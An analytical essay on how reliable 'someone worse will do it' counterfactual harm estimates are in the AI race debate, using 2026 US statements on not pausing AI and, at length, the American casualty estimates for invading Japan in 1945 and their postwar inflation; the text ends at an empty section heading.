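# How reliable are counterfactual harm estimates used to justify risky AI deployment?

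## What does "if we don't, someone worse will" claim?

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, explained why he would not slow the development of artificial intelligence. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". The calls for a slowdown that week came from people at the companies building the technology. Two days earlier, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab could responsibly keep going at full speed for much longer. In his view, none had got good enough at making AI systems do what their makers intend, or at monitoring them. Bessent treated China pulling ahead as a greater danger than the one Pachocki described, which he did not deny.

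Long before AI, people often justified a dangerous step by saying that holding back would have led to greater harm. An arms dealer says the customer would have gone elsewhere, and a general says the bombardment shortened the war. In AI the usual wording is "if we don't, someone worse will", and both companies and governments rely on it. The argument depends on a counterfactual harm estimate, which is an estimate of the harm that would follow if an actor did not take the step it is defending. People who use the argument often give no figure, and Bessent gave none. But "worse" is a comparison of amounts, so anyone who uses the argument is committed to at least a rough estimate.

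### Two futures, one of them invisible

Bessent was comparing a future in which American labs carry on with one in which they stop and China does not. His argument works only if the second would be more harmful, and at most one of them will happen. If America carries on and nothing terrible follows, Bessent's supporters will say the policy worked, and his critics will say a pause would have been just as safe. If something terrible does follow, his supporters can still say that a pause would have been worse. Hardly any outcome could refute the claim by itself, so the quality of the estimate behind it matters a lot.

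A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if someone had acted differently. A driver stuck on the motorway who says "the train would have got me there by nine" is making one. The driver didn't take the train, but it ran anyway, so anyone can check the claim fairly well by looking up when it arrived. Claims about an AI pause can't be checked this way, because China might behave differently if America stopped, whereas the train runs to the same schedule with or without one more passenger.

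Bessent's baseline is the future in which America stops. A baseline is the situation we compare an action with to measure its harm or benefit, and the result can depend heavily on which one we choose. A coat at "30 per cent off" the recommended price is no bargain if the same shop charged that much last month. Likewise, a company that releases a dangerous AI model adds all of the model's danger if nobody else has one, but the same release may seem to add almost nothing if a careless competitor has already released something similar.

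Two measures of risk follow from this. Absolute risk is the whole risk in a situation, with no baseline subtracted. Marginal risk is the risk that one system or action adds to a stated baseline. If someone walking home over ice has a 3 in 100 chance of falling in worn trainers, and would have a 2 in 100 chance in good boots, the absolute risk is 3 in 100 and the marginal risk of the trainers is 1 in 100. Both figures are correct, but the walker has reason to care about the absolute risk, while a shop defending its trainers will cite the marginal risk. People who argue that someone worse would do it anyway are arguing about marginal risk, and often claim that it is below zero.

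### Where the claim can fail

The claim first requires that the rival will act. Some evidence supports Bessent on this. In the week after his remark, the Chinese Foreign Ministry pushed back on American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. Both can be true, because a country can refuse to stop without racing to build the most dangerous version of the technology. The claim therefore depends on which step the rival is supposed to take, which "won't pause" doesn't specify.

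The claim also depends on why the rival acts. A rival may take the step only because the first actor held back, as when a fishing boat takes a shoal that another boat left alone. This is replacement. A rival may instead take the step whatever anyone else does, as when a factory dumps waste in a river whether or not a second factory downstream does the same. This is addition, because the second factory's waste would add to the total. People who say "someone worse will" usually assume replacement, but their case may be one of addition. If a reckless competitor is 90 per cent likely to release a dangerous model whether or not a careful company releases one, the careful company's restraint still means one fewer dangerous model, however reckless the competitor is. For the defence to succeed, the careful company's own step must make the rival either less likely to act or less harmful when it does.

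Read literally, "the Chinese won't pause" means that China will build these systems whatever America does, so American systems would add to the Chinese ones rather than replace them. That alone gives America no reason to build. Bessent feared losing the lead, which only one country can hold at a time, even though the dangers of both countries' systems add up. His argument still needs the premise that an American lead makes Chinese systems less harmful, and he supplied it in November. In remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American labs had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems. That is a serious argument about hacking. It is much weaker for the danger Pachocki had written about, because if a system's own makers cannot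 control it, a second builder mostly adds another chance of an accident.

When a rival would take the same step depends on how far behind it is. In April 2026 Bessent said that American AI was only three to six months ahead of China's (Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). At the end of May he said China was "trailing substantially" (IANS, *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). He may have meant the same thing both times, since six months is a long time in this field. Even within his range, the policy implications vary considerably. If China kept its pace, a one-month American pause would use up a third of a three-month lead but only a sixth of a six-month one, and a one-year pause would eliminate either lead. "We can't pause" doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also doesn't account for the benefits of delay. If a rival takes the step a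 year later, that leaves a year to develop better safeguards, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft.

The force of "if we don't, someone worse will" depends on how much worse the outcome would be. If nothing else matters once China is ahead, the harm of falling behind is effectively unlimited, and no risk that America ran could outweigh it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) could completely dominate the rest. If it could not, coming second would be a finite loss, to be weighed against the dangers of hurrying. The argument also depends on who judges which developer is worse. Katja Grace, writing in TIME in 2023, noted that the "we" usually means researchers in the West, or even those at one particular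 company. Two companies can each make the argument about the other, but at most one of them can be right on any single measure of recklessness.

Real rivals react to each other, rather than keeping to a timetable like the train, as this section has assumed so far. The acceleration effect is the extent to which an actor's own step makes its rivals move sooner or faster. Grace illustrates it with a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. Once he sprints, Bob very likely will too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint to racing and race only if they believe that others will. In that situation, an American Treasury Secretary who says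 "the Chinese won't pause" is both making a forecast and telling Beijing that America won't pause, and Chinese officials can then make the same argument about America. Rendall and colleagues therefore advise the United States to avoid provoking a race that China may not yet be running.

Nobody in this debate has shown how much one party's hurrying speeds up its rivals. The trust dilemma optimistically assumes that governments are informed and rational, and a rival already moving as fast as it can cannot speed up. But any such effect would weaken the defence, because whatever harm a rival does as a result of another party's hurrying should be attributed to the party that hurried.

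Finally, the claim assumes that acting and holding back are the only options. Bessent's own diary for 2026 suggests otherwise:

- In May he said that American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing, as reported by Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.
- Eight days after saying that America could not pause, he told Curi and Caputo that it was open to talks on "avoiding shared risks".
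- Later in September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. By November Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, he announced an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Competition, he told his interviewer, had nothing to do with it.

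A defender of Bessent could fairly say that none of these steps slows anyone's development of AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A joint slowdown may well be unachievable, but America could still carry on with stronger safeguards, slow down only the riskiest work, or offer to stop if China stops and let inspectors check. An estimate showing that stopping alone is worse than carrying on does not show whether carrying on as before is better than any of these options.

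### Wrong estimates and motivated ones

Each of these parts is hard to judge, so honest people will get them wrong. Such mistakes differ from motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one already wants. Suppose a dieter steps on the bathroom scales, dislikes the number, and keeps shifting her feet and trying again until she gets a reading she likes. Every reading was genuine and she hasn't lied, but the result is biased because she rechecked only the readings she disliked. An estimate reached this way could still be correct by luck. The flaw is in how the evidence was weighed, and a single wrong estimate isn't enough to reveal it.

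A long run of misses can reveal bias in forecasts. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the actual costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels with the estimates available when officials decided to build. Uncertainty alone should have produced errors in both directions, but 86 per cent of the projects cost more than estimated. Across the whole sample, actual costs averaged 28 per cent above the estimates, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected optimism as an explanation because forecasters would surely have learned from their mistakes in that time. They concluded that the forecasters were lying to get projects started, but granted that final proof would require questioning a large sample of forecasters about their intentions. Martin Wachs had earlier done this on a small scale,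 and American transit planners told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

A more innocent explanation also deserves some weight. If officials choose the cheapest-looking of many honest proposals, they will tend to choose ones whose estimates were too low by chance. The chosen projects will then overrun even if nobody deliberately understated the cost. The same selection probably operates in AI. If ten companies make honest but uncertain guesses about the harm of holding back, the one with the highest guess is the most likely to go ahead. Errors that all favour the decision therefore show that the process is biased, but it takes further evidence to show that any person involved is biased.

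A railway's final cost can be compared with its forecast, but no one can observe what would have happened if a developer had not deployed its model. An auditor therefore has to check related predictions that can be tested, such as when a rival would release a comparable model. If the errors consistently make the rival look faster or more reckless than it proved to be, they follow the same one-sided pattern that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found.

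Figures that grow after the decision are another sign. An honest estimator revises when she learns something, and she cannot know in advance which way the news will push her. If she expects to raise her figure next year, she should raise it now. So when the estimated harm of holding back climbs year after year, and no new evidence about the rival has come in, the likeliest thing to have grown is the need to justify what was done. (New evidence does sometimes come in, from a former enemy's archives for instance, and then a higher figure may be quite proper.)

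People can also mislead without changing a figure, by quoting only the convenient end of a range. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, its prospectus called 10 per cent a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the prospectus presented the best possible outcome to investors as the expected one. A builder benefits from quoting the low end of a cost range, while someone defending a dangerous step by the harm it prevented benefits from quoting the high end of the harm estimate. Bessent gave a range of three to six months for the American lead, but anybody who wanted a pause to look ruinous could quote only the three.

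Defenders of the American decision to drop atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 argue that it saved the lives an invasion would have cost. This case is useful for studying these signs because the wartime planning documents survive, so historians can compare later claims about lives saved with the planners' earlier estimates.

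## What did American planners expect an invasion of Japan to cost?

In the summer of 1945, American commanders were planning two landings on Japan's home islands. The first, Operation Olympic, would send 766,700 troops to southern Kyushu, the southernmost of the four main islands, from 1 November. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Directive for Operation "Olympic"* (1945) listed its purposes as tightening the blockade and bombing of Japan, destroying enemy forces and supporting further advances. The second, Operation Coronet, would send just over a million troops to the plain around Tokyo. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Development of Operations in the Pacific* (1945) set a target date of 1 March 1946 for Coronet, which would have used airfields captured on Kyushu, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invasion That Didn’t Happen*. The chiefs had ordered only Olympic. They thought taking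 Kyushu might be enough to bring surrender, and left the decision on Coronet for later.

These landings are the baseline for the claim that the atomic bombs saved American lives, so it matters how many American casualties the planners expected and how they estimated them.

Most of those figures are for casualties, meaning killed, wounded and missing together. In the fullest wartime estimate, 40,000 of the 193,500 casualties, or about one in five, were deaths. Mistaking casualties for deaths therefore makes the expected death toll look about five times as high. The ratio is only a rule of thumb, and "killed in action" slightly understates the final toll because some of the wounded die later and some of the missing are already dead. Planners separately counted non-battle casualties, mostly from sickness and accidents.

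### Half a million dead

The earliest of the large estimates was based on the battle for Saipan, a small island in the Marianas that American forces captured in July 1944. Nearly 30,000 Japanese soldiers, 97 per cent of the garrison, fought to the death there. In late August, planners working for the Joint Chiefs (the heads of the armed services and the president's chief of staff) estimated that one American had been killed, and several wounded, for every seven Japanese killed on Saipan. They assumed that Japan might use 3.5 million soldiers to defend the home islands. At the same ratio, half a million Americans would be killed and many times that number wounded.

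This "Saipan ratio" estimate depends on the number of Japanese troops and the ratio of American to Japanese deaths, and other wartime documents give quite different values for both. In May 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee expected about 2 million troops in Japan by November, which would reduce the estimate from half a million American dead to 286,000. The ratio was also much more favourable in the campaigns of General Douglas MacArthur, who was to command the invasion. Between March 1944 and May 1945, 13,742 of his troops and 310,165 Japanese were killed, or about one to 22. With that ratio and 2 million defenders, the estimate falls to under 90,000. The calculation also assumes that the Americans would have to kill practically every Japanese soldier in the country. That had nearly happened on Saipan, but nobody knew whether it would happen after a landing near the capital.

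Former president Herbert Hoover gave a similar figure without showing how he reached it. In a memorandum to President Truman in late May 1945, he argued for offering Japan peace terms it might accept, and said that such a peace would save between 500,000 and 1 million American lives. He used this counterfactual harm estimate to support negotiation, not to defend the atomic bomb.

Truman asked several advisers for comments, including Secretary of War Henry Stimson. The Army's planning staff told Stimson that Hoover's lower figure, 500,000 deaths, was far too high for the campaign as planned, and General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, agreed. A rough check supports them. If one casualty in five is a death, 500,000 deaths means 2.5 million casualties, but Olympic and Coronet together called for about 1.8 million troops. To suffer that many casualties, the Army would have had to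 replace its entire landing force and keep fighting long after Tokyo fell. That was possible, since the planners themselves warned that Japanese armies might ignore a surrender and have to be beaten everywhere, but the planned campaign didn't include this longer fighting.

Hoover's warning still had some effect. According to an article on the History News Network, it reached Truman during the fighting on Okinawa, the bloodiest American campaign of the Pacific war. Two of the advisers replied in writing on 13 June. The next day Truman told Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, to arrange a meeting on the invasion.

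### An "educated guess"

Leahy's memorandum of 14 June asked for estimates of the killed and wounded in an invasion, and of the losses if America relied on blockade and bombing instead. He wrote that Truman meant to decide with the aim of losing as few American lives as possible. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, writes in the agency's *The Final Months of the War With Japan* that the request unsettled some of the planners. The senior Navy planner, Admiral Donald Duncan, told his Army counterpart that it was "late in the day to be making decisions", because the chiefs had ordered the Kyushu landing three weeks earlier.

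The Joint War Plans Committee, which drafted plans for the chiefs, produced its estimates within a day. It expected 193,500 casualties, including 40,000 killed, under the main plan, which was to invade southern Kyushu and then the Tokyo plain. If Japan surrendered after landings in southern and north-western Kyushu, the committee expected 132,500 casualties, including 25,000 killed. If all three landings were needed, it expected 220,000 casualties, including 46,000 killed. Even this highest death toll is less than a tenth of Hoover's lower figure.

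The committee warned that casualties were "not subject to accurate estimate" and called its table an "educated guess". Japanese resistance had varied too much, from the short, bloody battle for Tarawa to an unopposed landing at Lingayen. The committee could not say whether Kyushu would be more like Okinawa or more like Leyte, in the Philippines, where losses had been lighter. It explained that casualties are highest during the assault from the sea, then depend on the length of the campaign and the strength of the opposition. But it gave no formula, so nobody can rerun its calculation with different inputs.

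Subtraction gives a rough casualty figure for southern Kyushu alone. Adding the Tokyo landing to the two on Kyushu raises the total from 132,500 to 220,000, so Tokyo accounts for 87,500. Subtracting that from the main plan's 193,500 leaves 106,000 for southern Kyushu, including 19,000 killed. According to the CIA study, the committee estimated whole sequences of operations, so it might not have given these same figures for each landing separately.

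Truman never received the table. The Joint Staff Planners, the senior officers to whom the committee reported, removed it the next day and put no other numbers in its place. The committee had said that it could not estimate the losses from relying on blockade and bombing instead, and that this would at best mean a long war. In their version, which is among the papers of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the planners wrote that it would mean a longer and "probably" more costly war. They made this comparison with no estimate of the losses from blockade and after deleting the one for invasion.

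Marshall had meanwhile asked MacArthur what casualties he was planning for. MacArthur's staff replied on 17 June with an estimate of 50,800 battle casualties in the first 30 days of an invasion of southern Kyushu and 105,050 in the first 90, plus 12,600 non-battle casualties. Marshall cabled again, stressing the president's worry about losses and asking whether these were real predictions or only a basis for medical planning. MacArthur answered that they were cautious figures for planning supplies and that actual losses would be much lower, but he did not say how much lower.

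MacArthur's explanation has some merit. A medical planner has good reason to estimate high, because spare hospital beds do less harm than a shortage. But the 90-day figure from MacArthur's staff was within one per cent of the 106,000 implied by the committee's table, and the staff of Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, separately expected 49,000 casualties in the first 30 days. MacArthur offered only his own confidence to counter this agreement between the estimates. He was also replying to Marshall, who had questioned a figure he disliked. According to the CIA study, many later readers have taken Marshall's question as a hint that the first answer was too high.

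### The White House, 18 June

The official record of the meeting is by its secretary, Brigadier General McFarland (1945), in *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House*. Marshall spoke first, reading from a digest that the Army's director of operations had prepared. Experience in the Pacific had been so varied, he said, that "it is considered wrong to give any estimate in numbers". He gave the president the results of earlier campaigns instead:

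| Campaign | American casualties | Japanese killed and captured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leyte | 17,000 | 78,000 | 1 to 4.6 |
| Luzon | 31,000 | 156,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Iwo Jima | 20,000 | 25,000 | 1 to 1.25 |
| Okinawa (incomplete) | 41,700 | 81,000 | 1 to 2 |

Marshall then read out that there was reason to believe casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu would be no higher than on Luzon, which meant at most 31,000. The day before, MacArthur's staff had sent a figure 64 per cent higher, which Marshall didn't mention. He read out a telegram in which MacArthur called the operation less likely to bring excessive losses than any alternative.

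Leahy disagreed with the choice of Luzon. He said the troops on Okinawa had lost 35 per cent in casualties and the fighting on Kyushu would be similar, so the same percentage of the landing force would be a good estimate. He asked how many men that force would have. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, objected that the only way forward on Okinawa had been a frontal attack on fortified positions, whereas Kyushu would have landings on three fronts and more room to manoeuvre. He expected a figure between Luzon's and Okinawa's, which on Marshall's numbers is between 31,000 and 41,700. Marshall told Leahy the landing force would have 766,700 men. According to McFarland's minutes, nobody then applied the 35 per cent rate to that force.

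Truman approved the Kyushu landing, saying he had hoped to avoid "an Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other". No one had given him a total casualty estimate for Kyushu, or for Kyushu and Tokyo together. Two days later King sent the other chiefs Nimitz's estimate of 49,000 casualties and wrote that they would have to give the president an estimate. Nimitz's figure for the first month alone was above the top of King's own range.

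The CIA study concludes that the planners apparently left the numbers out because they feared how Truman would react. These officers wanted him to approve an invasion, so they had a reason to prefer low figures, while someone defending the bomb after the war would have a reason to prefer high ones. The June estimates are therefore a useful check on the later ones, though not a neutral one.

### Two sums

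Leahy's method multiplies the number of American troops by a loss rate from an earlier battle. It takes one line:

0.35 × 766,700 = 268,345 casualties, or about 54,000 dead at one in five.

This is two and a half times what MacArthur's staff and the committee expected for southern Kyushu. Okinawa was a sensible comparison, but Leahy's percentage and Marshall's total probably counted different groups of men, which may explain much of the gap. The ground forces on Okinawa had suffered 34,000 casualties by then, which is 35 per cent of about 97,000 men. Yet the CIA study puts the force for Kyushu at about three times the one that landed on Okinawa. If that comparison uses Marshall's total, some 250,000 Americans landed on Okinawa. Leahy's percentage therefore seems to describe the units that did most of the fighting, and he was about to apply it to everybody in the operation. If three times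 as many troops suffered three times as many ground casualties, the total would be 102,000, very close to the staff estimates.

The other method takes the ratio of American to Japanese losses in an earlier battle and applies it to the number of defenders, as the Saipan calculation did. Marshall had given Truman the ratios in his table and a forecast of 350,000 Japanese on Kyushu. Luzon's ratio of one to five gives 350,000 ÷ 5 = 70,000 American casualties. The table below repeats the calculation for two other battles and two other counts of the defenders: nearly 600,000, the American estimate by the second week of August, and 900,000, the strength that captured Japanese documents showed after the war.

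| Battle used for comparison | 350,000 defenders | 600,000 defenders | 900,000 defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luzon | 70,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| Okinawa | 175,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 |
| Iwo Jima | 280,000 | 480,000 | 720,000 |

The same method, applied without arithmetic errors, gives answers that differ tenfold, from 70,000 to 720,000. The ratios were also still changing. By 11 July the count for Okinawa had risen to 46,700 American casualties and 119,000 Japanese losses, a ratio of about one to 2.5 instead of one to 2. That change alone would cut the 175,000 estimate to about 137,000.

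All nine figures assume that the Americans would have to kill or capture every defender, so an early surrender would make them too high. But the ratios may understate the danger at sea. American Heritage points out that suicide pilots had flown more than 300 miles to reach American ships off Okinawa, and would not have had to fly that far to reach ships off Kyushu.

### What the intercepts showed

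Marshall's figure of 350,000 was a forecast for November 1945 that dated from 1944. Intelligence officers had projected that Japan would have six combat divisions on Kyushu by that November, plus two depot divisions that held equipment and trained replacements. They checked the forecast mainly against intercepted Japanese radio messages, because the Allies had no useful spies in Japan and American codebreakers had been reading large numbers of Japanese army messages since the end of 1943.

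American intelligence counted 246,000 men on Kyushu in mid-May and 300,000 two days before the White House meeting. In mid-July the count reached 375,000, passing the figure forecast for November. On 21 July analysts reported three more divisions and raised the count to 455,000. By 2 August they had confirmed eleven combat divisions and about 534,000 men (545,000 with the troops on some outlying islands), and within days the count was approaching 600,000. Two of the divisions discovered after the White House meeting had been on Kyushu since early May, so the island already held six divisions on the day Marshall told Truman to expect six in November.

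The location of these troops was worse news than their number. Planners had expected three combat divisions in southern Kyushu, where the Americans meant to land. By early August they could identify seven there, with more on the way. Marshall had also assured Truman that American ships and aircraft would cut Japan's reinforcement routes to the island. But on 29 July MacArthur's intelligence chief, Major General Charles Willoughby, reported that reinforcements were still arriving and that air attack had apparently not seriously affected their routes. If this continued, he wrote, the Americans might have to attack at a ratio of one to one, "which is not the recipe for victory".

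On 4 August the Joint War Plans Committee recommended that commanders prepare alternatives, and its staff began studying landings in northern Honshu, near Sendai, and directly on the Tokyo plain. When Marshall asked MacArthur for his opinion, MacArthur replied that he did not believe the reports. He said intelligence had always shown enemy strength growing before his operations and had always been wrong. But the CIA study finds that when such estimates had erred in his campaigns, they had tended to be too low. The intercepts had identified all 14 combat divisions that Japanese records later confirmed were on Kyushu. MacArthur had accepted the forecast that suited his plan and rejected the better evidence against it, which is consistent with motivated reasoning.

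The build-up made most of the June figures obsolete. The committee's table, the estimates from MacArthur's and Nimitz's staffs, and Marshall's comparison with Luzon all dated from when planners expected about 350,000 Japanese troops on Kyushu. The close agreement between the three staffs is therefore weaker evidence, because they could all have been wrong for the same reason. The build-up also weakened King's case for a figure below Okinawa's, which relied on room to manoeuvre, because the Japanese were filling the landing area with troops.

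It is harder to say how far the estimates should have risen. If casualties grew in proportion to the number of defenders, which is only a guess, the committee's implied 106,000 for southern Kyushu would become about 182,000 with 600,000 Japanese on the island, and about 273,000 with 900,000. Willoughby himself noted that some of the new units lacked men and equipment, and the chiefs might have moved, postponed or dropped the landing. They were due to discuss the build-up when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. The CIA study found no record of anyone revising the casualty estimates by then.

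A much larger estimate appeared that July, but it was not based on the intercepts. William Shockley, a physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, was advising the War Department. On 21 July he wrote to Edward Bowles, a scientific adviser there, to propose a broader study of casualties that would examine whether nations in past wars had resisted as stubbornly as their soldiers did in battle. If they had, he wrote, America would probably have to kill 5 to 10 million Japanese and suffer 1.7 to 4 million casualties, including 400,000 to 800,000 dead. Ptak, a bookseller, reproduces the letter's main passage from a 1997 article by the historian D. M. Giangreco. StrategyPage's *Book Review* calls that article the first detailed analysis of how officials calculated the casualty projections.

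These numbers depended on the result of a study that nobody had yet done. Shockley used them to show why the study's question deserved an answer, and did not present them as a forecast for Olympic and Coronet. They also came late, since Stimson had already left for the Potsdam conference in Germany when Shockley submitted his proposal.

The table lists the estimates by date. All of them count only American losses, and a dash means the author gave no figure.

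| Date | Author and purpose | Method | Casualties | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1944 | Joint Chiefs' planners, for long-term strategy | Saipan ratio, 3.5 million defenders | Many times the deaths | 500,000 |
| May 1945 | Hoover, to argue for peace terms | Not shown | – | 500,000 to 1 million |
| 15 June 1945 | Joint War Plans Committee, to brief Truman: all of Kyushu, then surrender | Judgement from Pacific battles | 132,500 | 25,000 |
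| 15 June 1945 | The same: southern Kyushu and Tokyo (main plan) | The same | 193,500 | 40,000 |
| 15 June 1945 | The same: all three landings | The same | 220,000 | 46,000 |
| 17 June 1945 | MacArthur's staff, for medical and supply planning: southern Kyushu | Not shown | 50,800 in 30 days; 105,050 in 90 days | – |
| 18 June 1945 | Marshall, to brief Truman: Kyushu | Comparison with Luzon | At most 31,000 in 30 days | – |
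| 18 June 1945 | King, in discussion: Kyushu | Between Luzon and Okinawa | 31,000 to 41,700 | – |
| 18 June 1945 | Leahy, in discussion: Kyushu | 35 per cent of 766,700 troops | 268,345 (not worked out at the meeting) | – |
| By 20 June 1945 | Nimitz's staff, for operational planning: Kyushu | Not shown | 49,000 in 30 days | – |
| 21 July 1945 | Shockley, to propose a study: defeat of Japan | 5 to 10 million Japanese dead | 1.7 to 4 million | 400,000 to 800,000 |

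## Were the postwar figures for lives saved inflated?

On 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Truman said in a radio address that he had used the atomic bomb to save "thousands and thousands of young Americans". LobeLog's *America's Hiroshima and Nagasaki 70 Years Later* traces the public defence of the bombings to that speech, which gave no estimate. By 1955 Truman was writing of half a million American lives, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush spoke of millions. The invasion never happened, so nobody had learned in the meantime how many people would have died in it.

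### From thousands to millions

Winston Churchill, who had been Britain's prime minister until late July, gave one of the earliest and highest figures. After Nagasaki he said the two bombs had saved at least 1.2 million Allied lives, a million of them American, according to The New Atlantis' *Why Were They Dropped?*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought this somewhat high and put the total at just under a million. Both estimates were of deaths, and both were higher than the 400,000 to 800,000 American dead in Shockley's letter of July 1945.

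In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* says criticism grew in 1946, especially after John Hersey's account of six Hiroshima survivors filled a whole issue of The New Yorker. Two years after the war, approval in a similar poll had halved.

Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered the critics in The Atlantic in December 1946. He had sat on the committee that recommended using the bomb. Emery and Pluff write in *What "Oppenheimer" Misses About The Decision to Drop the Bomb* that he wrote the article at Truman's request. Compton believed the bomb had saved "hundreds of thousands — perhaps several millions — of lives, both American and Japanese". His estimate spans more than a factor of ten and doesn't separate American lives from Japanese ones.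 Truman wrote to thank him within days and mentioned that he had also told Henry Stimson, the former Secretary of War, to assemble the facts.

Stimson's article appeared in Harper's Magazine in February 1947. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the same committee, had urged him to reply to the critics, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes in *Stimson on the Bomb*, its introduction to Stimson (1947). Groves and Harvey Bundy, Stimson's wartime aide, helped with the text, and Bundy's son McGeorge did much of the drafting. History News Network's *Why Americans Have Been Duped over the Use of the Atomic Bomb* treats this as evidence of a fraud. Former officials often have help with their writing, though, and the help doesn't make a figure wrong. But Stimson, Conant, Groves and the elder Bundy were defending a project they had worked on.

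*The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) became famous for its casualty figure. Stimson wrote that he "was informed", by someone he didn't name, that the operations might result in "over a million casualties, to American forces alone". He counted casualties, not deaths, and Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* kept that word when it reported on the article. At the wartime rule of thumb of one death for every five casualties, his figure means a little over 200,000 deaths. A historical study for the U.S. Army (1957) still called his article the first authoritative explanation of the decision.

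Truman gave his own number in a reply to James Cate, a historian co-editing the official history of the Army Air Forces, who wrote in December 1952 to ask about the order to drop the bomb. In his first draft, Truman recalled asking General Marshall at the Potsdam conference how many casualties to expect from an invasion, and Marshall answering that "one quarter of a million would be the minimum". The CIA study of the invasion plans traced the drafts at the Truman Library and found that Truman's staff added "as much as a million" so that he would not seem to contradict Stimson.

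The finished letter, dated 12 January 1953 and reproduced as Truman (1953) in *Truman's Reflections on the Atomic Bombings*, therefore gives a range of 250,000 to a million American casualties and credits all of it to Marshall. Because the letter was written with knowledge of the former Secretary of War's figure of a million, it added little independent support for that figure. To readers, however, it looked like a second source, with a president quoting his top general.

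The letter also mixes up lives and casualties. Truman wrote that he had asked Marshall what the toll of the landings would be "in lives", but he gave the answer in casualties. In his 1955 memoirs, he wrote that Marshall had feared losing half a million American lives. Kuznick lists this among the steps by which the estimates grew. Mises Wire calculates that the casualty range in the letter would mean 50,000 to 250,000 deaths. By that calculation, the number of deaths Truman attributed to Marshall's estimate at least doubled within two years, though Truman cited no new document.

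Kuznick's list also includes Bush's statement that Truman's decision had "spared millions of American lives". "Millions" means at least two million deaths, which is more than the roughly 1.8 million troops assigned to the two planned landings. The table gives each claim as a number of American deaths. For claims about casualties, I counted one death for every five casualties.

| Date | Who | Claim | Credited to | American deaths implied |
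|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Truman, on the radio | "Thousands and thousands" of lives | – | No figure |
| August 1945 | Churchill | 1 million American lives | – | 1 million |
| December 1946 | Compton | Hundreds of thousands to several million lives, American and Japanese | – | Cannot be separated |
| February 1947 | Stimson | Over 1 million American casualties | Unnamed informant | Over 200,000 |
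| By January 1953 | Truman, first draft to Cate | At least 250,000 casualties | Marshall | At least 50,000 |
| January 1953 | Truman, final letter | 250,000 to 1 million casualties | Marshall | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| 1955 | Truman, memoirs | 500,000 American lives | Marshall | 500,000 |
| 1991 | Bush | "Millions" of American lives | – | At least 2 million |

Measured in deaths, the claims do not rise steadily over time. Churchill's is one of the earliest and the second highest. The lowest comes from Truman's unedited private recollection in 1953, and it is close to the 220,000 casualties that the Joint War Plans Committee expected in June 1945 if all three landings were needed. The clearest inflation came afterwards, when the staff added the figure of a million and when casualty figures were restated as lives.

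### What did Marshall say?

Truman told Cate that he had put his question to Marshall at a Potsdam meeting attended by Stimson, Leahy, King, Eisenhower and others, and that the military men had all agreed with Marshall's answer. The CIA study found no record of such a meeting. None of the men Truman listed ever described it, and their schedules for 22 July, the most likely day, seem to rule it out unless it was very short. Truman did talk with Churchill that day while Marshall and Leahy were in the room. He may have combined several conversations in his memory, as people often do after seven years.

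Marshall could still have said something like it. On 24 July he told the Allied commanders that Japan had about 500,000 troops on Kyushu and the islands near it, so he knew the forecast he had given Truman in June was out of date. Given that news, a quarter of a million casualties would have been a reasonable estimate. The CIA study calls this reading fair but conjectural. Even Air & Space Forces Magazine, which defends the high estimates, grants that there is no independent evidence of what Marshall said and that Truman may have embellished it.

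### The dispute over the half million

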